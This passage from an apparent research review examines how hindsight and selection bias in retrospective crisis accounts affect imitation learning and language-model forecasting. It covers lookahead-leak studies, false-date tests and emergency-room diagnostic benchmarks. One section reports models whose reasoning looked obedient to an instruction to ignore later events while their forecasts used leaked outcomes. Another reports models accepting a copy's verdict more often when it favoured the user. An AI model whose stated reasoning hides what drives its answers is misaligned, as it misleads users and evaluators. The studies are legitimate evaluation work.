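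They extend the argument to language models. The words a model generates are its actions, and the hidden state is whatever human writers knew or intended that their text doesn't show. The danger is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect more. They illustrate the error with an imagined conversation with a fast-food chatbot that keeps getting the menu wrong, but they do not measure how often real language models make it.

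*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) explains when the delusion is large. An imitator can infer the hidden state from the expert's actions and from how the world responds to them. If the expert acts consistently and the world responds noisily, most of the evidence comes from the actions, and the imitator goes badly wrong once it chooses the actions itself. Retrospective accounts probably come close to this case, because writers who know the outcome are consistent about what should have been done, while the signals during a crisis are noisy.

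The effect appeared in a neural network trained on the slot machines. It predicted the expert's choices about as well as theory allows, but did much worse than the expert when it had to play for itself. The proposed remedy first lets the agent act without knowing the hidden state, so that it learns to infer that state from the results of its actions alone. The agent then uses this skill to interpret the expert's demonstrations. In three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, the method clearly beat plain copying. In two of the three, it matched DAgger, a method in which the learner can ask the expert what to do in each new situation.

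The people historians write about can't answer new questions, and nobody can practise on a past war. Vuorio and colleagues (2022) prove that a learner could still recover the right policy from recordings alone, but their proof requires infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, in which every action is tried repeatedly in every situation while the hidden state stays fixed. Historical records don't meet these conditions. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, happened once and lasted thirteen days.

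Removing the delusion does not teach an agent to check. The corrected policy still imitates what the expert would do in whichever state seems likely, so on a single alarm it would evacuate 20% of the time, with an average loss of 18. According to the paper, its corrected policy may not be the quickest way to discover the hidden state, since that can require deliberate exploration.

#### Two related problems

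Some influences on the recorded action are hidden from the expert as well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses airline tickets as an example. Experts set a profit margin knowing about seasons and events, but the final price also depends on operating costs they could not foresee, so the recorded price isn't quite the one they intended. In an emergency, a garbled radio order would have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues use older parts of the record to filter out such disturbances, assuming that a disturbance adds to the intended action and fades after a known time. That assumption suits measurements better than prose. Even when it holds, their imitator can at best average over what the expert might have known, given the history so far.

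A learner can also go wrong when it sees everything relevant. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving program that sees the dashboard as well as the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. The paper also cites another group's experiment, in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than a network without them, but had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove. Skill at predicting what comes next in crisis documents is therefore weak evidence that a model would decide well in a crisis.

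### Learning from what worked

One way to build an agent is to train it on records of past attempts, each labelled with its final score, and then ask it for a high score. Decision Transformer, a system that works this way, does what agents typically did in the attempts that ended well. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that this method fails when luck affects the score.

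In their simplest example, an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or choose between two gambles. One gamble gives 1 about half the time but averages −2.5. In records of random play, a third of the attempts that scored exactly 1 were lucky gambles. A model trained on these records and asked for a score of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could get 1 every time.

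More data of the same kind does not help. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a model trained on five million recorded steps won only about 60% of its games, no better than one trained on 5% of those steps.

A theorem in the paper states exactly when the method works. Asking for an outcome reliably produces it if and only if

P(next state | history so far) = P(next state | history so far, outcome)

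How an attempt ended must give no information about how chance events turned out along the way. The lucky gambles violate this condition because the gamble succeeded in every attempt that scored 1.

This approach also fails in the alarm example. The best possible result, a loss of zero, occurs only when someone holds and the threat is false. A model trained to reproduce that result would always hold, and its average loss of 20 would be the worst of any strategy in the table. Something similar could happen when a user asks a language model to answer as a brilliant commander whose city survived unharmed, although a prompt is a much looser instruction than a numerical score.

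Paster and colleagues fix the method by grouping attempts according to what the agent did and labelling each attempt with its group's average score. The lucky gamble is then labelled −2.5, and the model stops choosing it. With this fix, the agent won about 80% of its games of 2048. However, the fix works only if the data include the losing attempts. An officer who ignores a warning and turns out to be right may become famous, while public records may include too few officers who ignored similar warnings and were wrong.

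#### Which alarms get written up

As the water-works alarms showed, selection can distort a record even if every account in it is fair. Of 100 alarms, let 5 be real. If all 5 real ones and 5 of the 95 false ones get written up, readers see alarms that are real 50% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. The general rule is simplest in odds:

published odds = true odds × (share of real alarms written up / share of false alarms written up)

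Here the true odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 19, but real alarms are 19 times as likely as false ones to be written up, so the odds in published accounts are even. A reader who knew what share of each kind gets written up could recover the true odds by dividing the published odds by 19, but for most kinds of crisis nobody knows those shares.

How much the error matters depends on whether there is time to check. With the losses from the earlier example and no time to check, a reader who believes the published rate evacuates every time and loses 10, while holding would lose 5 on average. If there is time, checking has the lowest average loss at both rates, so the false belief does no harm.

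Checking protects an agent against a moderately skewed record, but not a heavily skewed one. If only one false alarm had been written up, readers would see a rate of 83%. Above 80%, evacuating at once seems better than checking first, so they would stop checking. Checking also goes unpraised when praise depends on outcomes.

### Do language models fit the theory?

The theorems describe a learner that copies actions and has no access to the hidden state. A language model trained on histories differs from that learner in ways that weaken the predictions.

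A model trained on these accounts learns much more than how often people took each action. In the alarm example, it can also learn that one threat in five is real and how large a loss each mistake causes. If it has learned arithmetic and some decision theory elsewhere in its corpus, it could calculate from these facts that checking has an expected loss of 4, even if it had never seen an account of anyone checking an alarm. The calculation is easy when the numbers are given, but in a real emergency the model has to estimate them itself, and its estimates may come from the skewed record.

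A model can also represent what a character knew separately from what the author knows. This helps it predict text, because a detective in a novel should not act on something that only the narrator has revealed. Good histories state both kinds of knowledge, as the Navy's report on the Vincennes does. In the formal model, such a text shows the learner *x* and *θ* separately, so *θ* is no longer hidden. The learner can then pick up how people act on what they know, which is what it needs. How strongly the theory applies therefore depends on how much of the writing about crises separates the two kinds of knowledge, and nobody seems to have measured that.

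Later training with feedback can teach the missing behaviour. If an agent practises on simulated alarms and is penalised for the results, it receives a penalty of 18 for copying and 4 for checking. It needs to try checking only occasionally, and a language model probably will, since people check things in many other kinds of text. The simulator needs a realistic rate of false alarms. If its designers built it from the ten published cases, half its alarms would be real, and the agent would learn the wrong rate.

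Ortega and colleagues recommend a different kind of feedback, in which an expert shows what they would have done in the situation the learner's own actions led to. They call learning to act from fixed recordings alone an open problem, and say it would remain even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of events.

#### A test with mathematics

The closest thing to a direct test on language models uses mathematical problems. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model write answers both unaided and with a full solution in view. They counted how often ten words that tend to signal doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check", appeared in the answers. The unaided answers contained 182.5 of these words on average, and the answers written with the solution in view contained 8.8.

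They then trained copies of the model on 800 answers of one kind or the other. Every answer in both sets was correct. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two standard tests. AIME 2024 is the harder of the two.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Trained on unaided answers | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Trained on answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 65.5 |

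This is good evidence for the third premise, that a model acquires the gaps in its training text. The text was correct in every case, but its writer already knew the answer, and training on it badly damaged the model's ability to find answers.

The result is a limited guide to crises. The answers written with the solution in view were about a sixth as long as the others, so the damage may come partly from missing steps as well as missing doubt. The training also concentrated on one kind of text, whereas a pretraining corpus mixes histories with everything else. In chemistry, scores rose quickly with a related method in which a model that can see the answer guides one that can't. Kim and colleagues think such training helps when the problems are much alike but hurts when the model later meets unfamiliar ones, and crises tend to be unfamiliar.

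The same paper offers some support for feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts when they reach the right answer, avoided the harm and slightly raised the AIME score, from 54.7 to 56.0. But this experiment began with an undamaged model, so it can't show that feedback would repair a damaged one.

### Writing the missing reasoning back in

A developer could try to restore the missing deliberation before training, as Ruan and colleagues did with the mathematical web pages described in the first section. They treated each passage as the product of unwritten thoughts, which GPT-4o-mini generated after reading the passage and the text before it. They then trained the small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on the thoughts and the original text together.

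Reconstructed reasoning helped more than extra text. On the MATH test, the small model scored more than twice as high as one trained on about 17 times as much original mathematical writing. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 33.6% and the other model scored 13.3%. Its GSM8K score fell to 20.2% when Ruan and colleagues mixed the reconstructed thoughts in as ordinary text, instead of linking them to their passages and marking them off from the author's words. This suggests that developers who train models on accounts of crises should label what people thought at the time and keep it separate from the historian's narrative.

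The small model could also improve itself. After a start on GPT-4o-mini's examples, it wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage and picked one at random, with chances proportional to

*w* = p(*Z*, *X*) / q(*Z* | *X*)

Here p(*Z*, *X*) is the probability the model assigns to the thought and the passage together, and q(*Z* | *X*) is the probability that it writes that thought after seeing the passage. The weight favours thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage likely. The model's MATH score rose over three rounds of this procedure. Its GSM8K score fell from round to round when it had only a few worked examples, but this decline disappeared after further training on such problems.

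In an account of a crisis, the weighting would favour hindsight. If the next passage reports a confirmed leak, that passage is more likely to follow the thought "this one is real" than "probably the cleaning store again", so the procedure tends to choose the first thought. In a single case, this may misrepresent what the engineer was thinking.

Across a whole corpus, though, the errors could cancel out if the model started with accurate estimates of how often engineers have each thought, and if the corpus covered every alarm. The confident thoughts it attached to real leaks and the doubtful ones it attached to false alarms would then average out to the right mixture. But published accounts don't cover every alarm. For the ten alarms that were written up, half the reconstructed thoughts would fit a real leak, although only one in twenty of all alarms was real. And a model that started with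 accurate estimates would already have the knowledge the training was meant to provide.

Records made during emergencies might supply some of that knowledge. The procedure needs example thoughts to start from, and these could come from transcripts of cockpit conversations or Federal Reserve meetings. Ruan and colleagues worked almost entirely with mathematical text, so applying the procedure to emergencies is still only a proposal.

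## Experiments on whether models can set aside what happened next

A simpler way to recover how a past crisis looked to the people in it would be to tell a model to ignore how the crisis ended. Fischhoff gave his students much the same instruction, and it helped them little. People who test models as forecasters have reason to hope it works better on models, because they could then use thousands of old questions that already have answers instead of waiting a year to check a forecast about next year. If the instruction worked, developers could also have a model practice on the missile crisis or the week Lehman Brothers failed.

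Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*. They prompted Meta's Llama-2 70B with the openings of 1,000 earnings calls (discussions of a company's results between executives and investors) held from September to November 2019. They told the model to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available at the time. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although the name did not exist until February 2020. Without the instruction to ignore later information, the figure was 12.2%, so the instruction prevented fewer than half of these mentions.

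The same model also picked the winners of very close races for the US House of Representatives with 70–80% accuracy, despite an instruction to use only information from before election day. Economists often treat the outcomes of such races as close to a coin toss, so forecasting skill is unlikely to explain the model's accuracy. The finding holds only if the candidates' biographies, taken from the website Ballotpedia, contained no hint of who had won.

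These tests can prove a leak but can't rule one out. A model might avoid the word "COVID" and still predict more supply chain trouble because it knows about the pandemic.

### Nine models and a date in 2023

To catch the hidden leaks as well, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, looked at how accurate the forecasts were. (This is a different team from the one that studied the 2026 Middle East conflict.) They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and sorted the questions by date:

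- 201 questions had an answer before April 2024, the earliest knowledge cutoff among the nine models. Every model had probably met the outcome in training.
- 276 questions got an answer only after January 2025, the latest cutoff. No model should have met the outcome.

The two sets add up to the 477 questions given in the abstract, although the methods section gives 470. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Following this instruction on the older questions requires them to simulate ignorance of the outcome, while they don't know the outcomes of the newer questions whether they follow it or not.

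The study grades forecasts with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

If the instruction worked perfectly and the questions were equally hard, a model would score about the same on both sets. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall, with 91% closed for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections leave a deeper trace in a model than business figures do. If so, simulated ignorance works worst on wars and other famous crises, the events people would most like to replay.

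#### Clean reasoning and leaked answers

A model's written reasoning can appear to follow the instruction to ignore later events even when its forecasts suggest otherwise. Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, then had GPT-4o check the reasoning for anything that became known only after the stated date. GPT-4o found nothing of this kind in about 98% of the reasoning, and human checkers agreed with it on 94% of a sample of 36. Yet the forecasts on the older questions were still too accurate for models that had ignored later events.

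The individual examples are less convincing than the averages. A Gemini model gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, reasoning that such ceasefires are rare. The study treats this as a remembered outcome with an argument added to justify it, but a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have said the same. The study also presents a forecast about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon as an example of true ignorance, but in it the model cites a report from 25 November 2024, nearly two years after the date at which its knowledge was supposed to stop.

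Three of the nine models had extra training in long reasoning. Their reasoning was slightly cleaner than the other six models', but their remaining gap was larger (0.097 against 0.067). Li and colleagues think this training rewards both obedient-looking reasoning and correct answers, so a model learns to produce the two together. A simpler possibility is that these three models remember more. The grouping is also debatable, because OpenAI released two of the six models classed as non-reasoning as reasoning models.

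#### Whether the newer questions were harder

Human forecasts suggest that the newer questions were no harder than the older ones, so difficulty probably didn't contribute to the gap. In the first two weeks after each question opened, the Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one.

However, this control doesn't account for how far ahead the model had to forecast. People forecasting an event in 2025 had read the news up to 2025, while a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have been forecasting it from January 2023. Such a model would probably do somewhat worse on the newer questions even without any leak, because the older ones were closer to that date.

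Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. The answers to some questions became known in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On these questions GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136 (lower is better), although DeepSeek did slightly worse on questions whose answers neither model could know. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, which was September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek. This is only one pair of models, but differences in question difficulty can't easily explain two abrupt changes at different dates.

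The leak is therefore well established, but its exact size is uncertain. The paper gives the models' gap as 0.13 when comparing them with humans and as 0.064 to 0.097 elsewhere, perhaps because the larger figure includes forecasts made without the instruction.

### What a false date does

Jia asked a narrower question with *HindsightBench*: how much does a date change a model's reading of the same economic figures? The 258 snapshots of the American economy run from January 2005 to June 2026. For each month, a model wrote eight short market hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. It did this under four conditions:

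- with the true date and other context from the period
- with the true date but without that context
- with neither
- with a date that was wrong by 66 months.

For example, September 2008 and March 2014 are 66 months apart, so shifting dates by 66 months can label one month's figures with the other's date.

Jia then compared eleven crisis months (six from the 2008–09 financial crisis, two from the start of the pandemic and three from 2022) with 36 calm months (all of 2013, 2014 and 2017). The crisis gap is the share of pessimistic predictions in the crisis months minus the share in the calm months.

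Adding the true date to undated figures widened the crisis gap by 14 to 33 percentage points in the 2026 models. The wider gap isn't necessarily due to hindsight, because a model given the date may draw on what forecasters knew at the time. In October 2008, they had good reasons for pessimism that were not yet in the official statistics.

The false dates are more telling. Jia sorted the same set of answers twice, once by the false date and once by the true one, and calculated

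effect of the false date = crisis gap by false date − crisis gap by true date

If a model based its forecasts on the figures, those forecasts would be more or less pessimistic according to the data's true dates, and the result would be negative or near zero. The result was strongly positive in most of the models, which means they forecast a crisis when data from another period was labelled with a crisis month. In the most affected models, at least 86% of answers mentioned the false year, and up to 77% referred to recognisable events.

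| Model | Generation | Effect of adding the true date (points) | Effect of a false date (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 32.6 | 45.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | 33.2 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 23.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 21.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 6.3 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | −4.7 (not significant) | 0.8 (not significant) |

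A shift of 66 months also changes the season, so Jia tried a shift of 72 months, which keeps the calendar month. The crisis gap by false date fell only from 25.3 to 18.4 points.

#### Why only the newer models?

Both effects appeared in all six models of the 2026 generation and in four of the five from 2025. Jia could measure the effect of adding the date in three 2024 models, and none of them showed it. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, reacted strongly to dates.

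The evidence on the 2024 models is limited. All three are versions of Llama, and two did no better than chance when Jia asked them directly which way the market had gone. The third, Llama 3.1 70B, could recall past market directions reasonably well but still showed no date effect. Jia excluded a fourth model because it returned too few usable answers. By one calculation, that model would have had the largest date effect of all.

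The date when a model's memory of market outcomes ends predicts the effect slightly better than its generation does. Among the models with measurable recall, none whose memory ended by April 2024 showed the effect, and all those with later memory did. Jia doubts that one more month of text could have caused the change. Training methods also changed over the same period, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

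Llama 3.1 70B's training text surely contained a lot of writing about 2008, yet the date didn't make the model more pessimistic. Exposure to retrospective accounts is therefore not enough to produce the effect, at least in this task.

#### Hiding the date

Models can often work out what year a snapshot comes from even when its date has been removed. GPT-5.5 identified the correct year for every undated snapshot from before 2025, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 95% of them. Similarly, Sarkar and Vafa found in 2024 that GPT-4 identified 70% of companies from extracts of earnings calls with the company's name removed. The models in Jia's experiment may therefore have used some hindsight in the undated condition, which would make the measured effect of the date too small.

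Other context from the period can be a stronger clue than the date. In GPT-5.4-mini, it added 19.4 points to the crisis gap, while the date added 14.4. An experiment that compared only fully labelled and fully masked figures would not have shown this difference.

#### How fragile the measurements are

The results also depend on how an operator runs the model. Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at three levels of precision; lower precision saves memory by storing the model's internal numbers with fewer digits. The effect of adding the date was 19.3 points at the 8-bit setting used for the main results, 17.2 at the coarser 4-bit setting, and 5.6 at the finer 16-bit setting, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of the false date at 16-bit was still 15.4 points. In another model, a small change in how the scoring software read the answers changed the date effect by 5.8 points.

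*HindsightBench* has one author and relies mainly on one task with American data and English prompts. In a smaller test, three models answered questions about the direction of Treasury yields on 65 dates. Adding the date affected the answers of all three, and the false date clearly affected those of two. Testing a mid-priced commercial model costs $19 to $30, so other researchers can easily check the results.

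### A forecast dated 2030

Jia's false dates fall within the same two decades as the data, and many have associations of their own. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) used a date with no history. They gave three openly available models the latest American growth, inflation and interest rates and asked for forecasts a year ahead. One prompt gave the true date, and the other said it was February 2030. Both prompts told the models not to use any knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the true date, so the forecasts should have been alike.

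In one experiment, researchers collected 100 forecasts per prompt for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. All three models failed, and the differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. When the prompt gave the true date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession. When it gave the date as 2030, they emphasized the risk of inflation more. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations under the true date were often sensible, such as that an interest rate this low points to a weak economy, and only the comparison with the 2030 forecasts gives a reason to doubt them.

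Eliseev and Seleznev list innocent reasons why a model might fail the test. Its forecasts might change with the year 2030 for some unrelated reason, or it might interpret the date in the prompt as allowing it to use all information up to that date. To check the first possibility, they tried other fake dates up to 2035. Most forecasts changed much less across the fake dates than between the true and fake dates, although one model's growth forecasts varied with the season.

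They also distinguish leaked outcomes from what they call *context bias*. A model asked to forecast from a past date has already learned from speeches, medical reports and commentary of the period that are not in the prompt. A forecaster at the time would have known many of these too, so using them isn't cheating. But the model will have no such background for events after its training ended. A good score on an old crisis can therefore overstate how well it would forecast a new one, even if it knows nothing about the old crisis's outcome.

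The second test allowed knowledge up to the true date. The models failed again, though this test doesn't separate context bias from leaked outcomes. At least one answer clearly included a leak, because Qwen3, forecasting inflation from August 2008, referred to the collapse in oil prices at the end of that year.

### Remembering figures that did not exist yet

Ignoring later events is harder still if the model's memory has merged earlier and later versions of the same fact. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth and then revise it, sometimes for years. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, could not keep the versions apart. When they asked for the first published figures, its answers best fit a weighted average of about 66% first figures and 34% revised ones. When they asked for the revised figures, the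 weights were about 41% and 59%.

A model that reconstructs the Federal Reserve's September 2008 meeting from memory might replace the growth estimate officials had at the time with the weaker, revised one. A historian relying on that account could then think the decision not to cut interest rates was more careless than it was.

Crane and colleagues also asked the model when major statistics had been released. Its dates were often close but sometimes a few days off, so on a typical day there was a good chance that it would treat at least one unpublished figure from the main series as known. They found weaker evidence that its memory of one quarter's growth was skewed towards surprises in the next quarter. That link appeared only when they controlled for other growth figures and forecasts, and they call it preliminary. The study tested only one model, which is now old. Jia's method avoids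 much of the difficulty by putting the figures available at the time into the prompt.

### Models whose training text stops at a date

If instructions can't remove later knowledge, developers can leave it out of the training text. Each model in a series of *chronologically consistent models* was trained only on text up to a given year, and a separate model, Talkie, was trained on text up to 1930. Such models can't reveal what happened after their cutoff dates unless later text gets into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book.

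The main drawback of date-limited models has been their small size. Eliseev and Seleznev describe the ones they knew of as several orders of magnitude smaller than leading models. A small model could make a poor decision because of its size rather than its training text.

A training cutoff also leaves in place every retrospective account written before it. Talkie's training text cannot cover the Second World War, but it could include more than a decade of memoirs and histories about the crisis of July 1914. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, is known for remarking on the eve of war that the lamps were going out all over Europe, but the remark comes from his memoirs, published in 1925. A model trained on text up to 1930 could learn it as part of the story of 1914, just as a modern model does.

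A date limit also does not restore the false alarms and deliberation that those earlier accounts left out. A direct test of the argument would need two models of the same size with the same date limit, one trained mainly on live records and the other mainly on retrospective accounts.

Text written entirely before the cutoff date can still carry later knowledge if someone chose it with the outcome in mind. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of an archive of old financial news that covers only companies that survived. A model trained on it would overestimate small companies' prospects. Diplomatic archives could have a similar bias if libraries digitise the letters of July 1914 before those from crises that did not lead to war.

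### Asking a copy that has not been told

Outcomes can also reach a model through the prompt. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on invented management decisions, whose outcomes the models couldn't have learned from their training text. All 20 showed some hindsight bias, averaging 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1.

When the information a model should ignore is in the prompt, it can use a neater remedy, the *blinded self-query*. The model deletes that information, sends the rest to a fresh copy of itself and reads the copy's answer. Christian and Mazor tried this on race and gender in decisions such as whether to approve a loan. To get a truly blind answer for comparison, they first recorded how Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 answered when the prompt mentioned neither.

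Asking the models how they would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender moved their answers further from the ones they gave without that information. GPT-4.1's average distance from its blind answer rose from 3.85 to 9.24 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a "yes"). When Christian and Mazor supplied the answer of a copy that had not been told the person's race and gender, both models mostly adopted it, and the average differences by race and gender were no longer statistically significant.

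The models were less reliable when they had to do the blinding themselves. GPT-4.1 queried its copy in at most 35% of cases under any instruction, and sometimes left "he" or "she" in the query. In a separate experiment on personal disputes, both models were more likely to accept the copy's verdict when it favoured the user.

This remedy wouldn't work for the missile crisis, because deleting the outcome from the prompt doesn't remove what the fresh copy learned in training. It might work for an incident that isn't in the training data. The water company could take its review, delete the hospital cases and the failure of sensor 4, cut everything after 02:31 and ask a fresh copy what the duty engineer should do next. The prompt would no longer reveal how the night ended, but it wouldn't include the two false alarms either. Christian and Mazor did not test known outcomes, so this use is an extrapolation.

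### When there is no outcome to leak

A model advising on a crisis that began last week can't know how it will end, so it can't make most of the errors described above. Those errors matter because they make models look better in practice runs on past crises than they would be in a live one. The study of the 2026 Middle East conflict avoided this problem.

Official cutoffs are only a rough guide to what a model knows. For seven models with an official cutoff, Jia compared that date with the last month for which the model could recall market outcomes. In five of them, recall ended before the official cutoff, by as much as eight months. This helps testers somewhat, because a model is less likely to know an outcome from just before its cutoff. But a model advising someone during a crisis may know little about the months that led up to it.

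Li and colleagues' newer questions give some idea of how well models forecast when they don't know the outcome. The models averaged 0.24 and the human forecasters 0.243, neither much better than answering 50% every time. The models, unlike the people, were also told to ignore everything since January 2023. These results are weak evidence against the idea that training on text written after the fact leaves models far worse than people at judging unfinished events.

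Jia's false dates are probably the most relevant to behaviour in a new crisis, because they led models to follow a familiar label rather than the figures in front of them. A new date has no such associations. When the month fell after a model's memory ended, adding the date changed the share of pessimistic predictions by about 7 points at most. But people in a crisis use other labels. An official might call a struggling bank "another Lehman", and a model might then give too little weight to the bank's financial accounts. None of these experiments tested that, but researchers could use Jia's design to do so by giving a model the same financial accounts with and without the comparison to Lehman.

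The experiments also tested only forecasts, risk estimates and other judgements. The models could not wait for another report or send someone to look, and a wrong answer had no consequences within the task. A model that passed all of these tests might still act too soon in an emergency, for example by ordering the evacuation of Mill Lane at the first alarm.

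## Tests on emergency-room notes

Emergency doctors write many of their notes before anyone knows what is wrong with the patient, while medical journals publish thousands of solved cases. Researchers have tested language models on both, which allows a rough comparison between accounts written before and after the diagnosis was known. Unlike the forecasting tests, some of these tests also track a model's judgement as new findings arrive.

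### Solved cases and open ones

A published case report describes one patient, often with a rare disease, and its author knows the diagnosis. For *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) collected 3,562 reports from a medical journal and had GPT-4o-mini delete the diagnosis and everything that happened after it. GPT-4o then picked the right diagnosis from four options in 87.9% of cases, and in 76.8% when given only the first fifth of each text.

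Perets and colleagues take this as a sign that models could help with early diagnosis. But whoever writes a case report chooses the facts knowing which ones mattered, so the first paragraph may reveal more than a doctor would learn in the first hour with a patient. GPT-4o had also probably trained on many of these reports, which appeared in an open journal between 2012 and 2020.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond MedQA*, a survey of medical tests for language models, similarly complain that textbook and journal cases simplify clinical practice so much that medical knowledge and a little reasoning are enough to solve them. Test builders can also filter the cases themselves, as Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did in *CLINICALMC* by excluding hospital records of patients who died.

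*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests models on emergency-room notes. The 2026 version has 25,174 notes on 3,437 patients who came to the emergency room of a large university hospital in San Francisco between March 2022 and March 2024. Access rules keep the notes off the open web, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them.

A doctor's note from an emergency visit can include the diagnosis reached at the end, so it is not purely a record made as the visit unfolded. Mehandru and colleagues therefore cut each note off before the section on how the visit went and replaced the name of the diagnosis with a marker. The words around the marker may still have revealed some diagnoses.

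Live notes have gaps too. Molina, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) warn in *ER-REASON*, the dataset's documentation, that busy emergency doctors don't write down all their reasoning. The dataset also leaves out visits that ended without a specified diagnosis, so cases where the doctors never worked out what was wrong are missing.

### Naming the diagnosis

The models did worst at naming the diagnosis. From the patient's history and the shortened note, they had to produce the exact billing code out of about 70,000. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.2 Thinking (GPT-5.2 set to reason at length before answering), matched the emergency doctor's code for 39.9% of patients and the broader category of disease for 45.1%. When a prompt made it consider general clinical principles before answering, it matched the exact code for 44.2%.

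These numbers show that the task is hard, but not that models are worse at it than people. The "correct" answer was whatever the emergency doctor recorded at the end of the visit, and later tests may have overturned it. Mehandru and colleagues also don't report how often a second doctor would have chosen the same code.

### Scoring a change of mind

A better test of the argument is whether a model revises its estimates sensibly when it receives new information. Medical educators introduced the *script concordance test* around 2000 to measure this skill in students. The student reads about a patient, considers a possible diagnosis, receives a new finding, and rates how it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The answer key comes from experienced doctors.

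Each case in ER-Reason has a list of three to five possible diagnoses and a series of findings, each paired with one of the diagnoses. In an invented example, a man arrives with chest pain, and the list contains a heart attack, pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).

1. His heart is racing. The finding is paired with the embolism, and the physicians score it 0, because fever or dehydration could also explain it.
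2. The tracing of his heart's electrical activity is normal. This is paired with the heart attack, and they score it −1, because an early heart attack can leave the tracing normal.
3. An X-ray shows a shadow in one lung. This is paired with pneumonia, and they score it +2.

After each finding, the model also ranks the whole list again. A model that answered −2 at the second step would be slightly too confident, while one that answered −2 at the third would have moved in the wrong direction. The measure of agreement, a weighted kappa, treats the second mistake as much worse:

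κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ), with *w*ᵢⱼ = |*i* − *j*| / 4

Here *i* is the physicians' score, *j* is the model's, *O*ᵢⱼ is how often that pair of scores occurred, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often it would have occurred by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Two emergency physicians independently scored each of the 787 findings in 194 cases, and a third settled their disagreements. In the paper's sample case, GPT-5.2 Thinking worked through four findings and reached the correct diagnosis, but its reasoning was wrong, which grading only the final answer would not have revealed.

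The test itself involves some hindsight. According to Molina and colleagues, the physicians who wrote the cases worked from the final diagnosis as well as the notes. They therefore knew how each case had ended when they decided which findings to give the model, much like doctors writing case reports for publication. A real patient would have produced many more findings that didn't help with the diagnosis.

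### What the physicians' reasons added

The models took the test under several conditions. In one, they received all the findings at once and only had to name the diagnosis. In another, they received the findings one at a time. In two more, they also received a physician's one-sentence reason for the score, either for the current finding only or for every finding so far.

| Model | Agreement on revisions (κ), unaided | The same, with the current reason | Right diagnosis, all at once (%) | Right diagnosis, in steps (%) | In steps, with all reasons (%) |
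|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.796 | 61.9 | 70.1 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.795 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.657 | 0.762 | 53.6 | 68.0 | 79.9 |
| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.809 | 58.8 | 65.5 | 77.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.756 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.771 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.672 | 0.795 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 81.4 |
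| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.719 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 77.3 |

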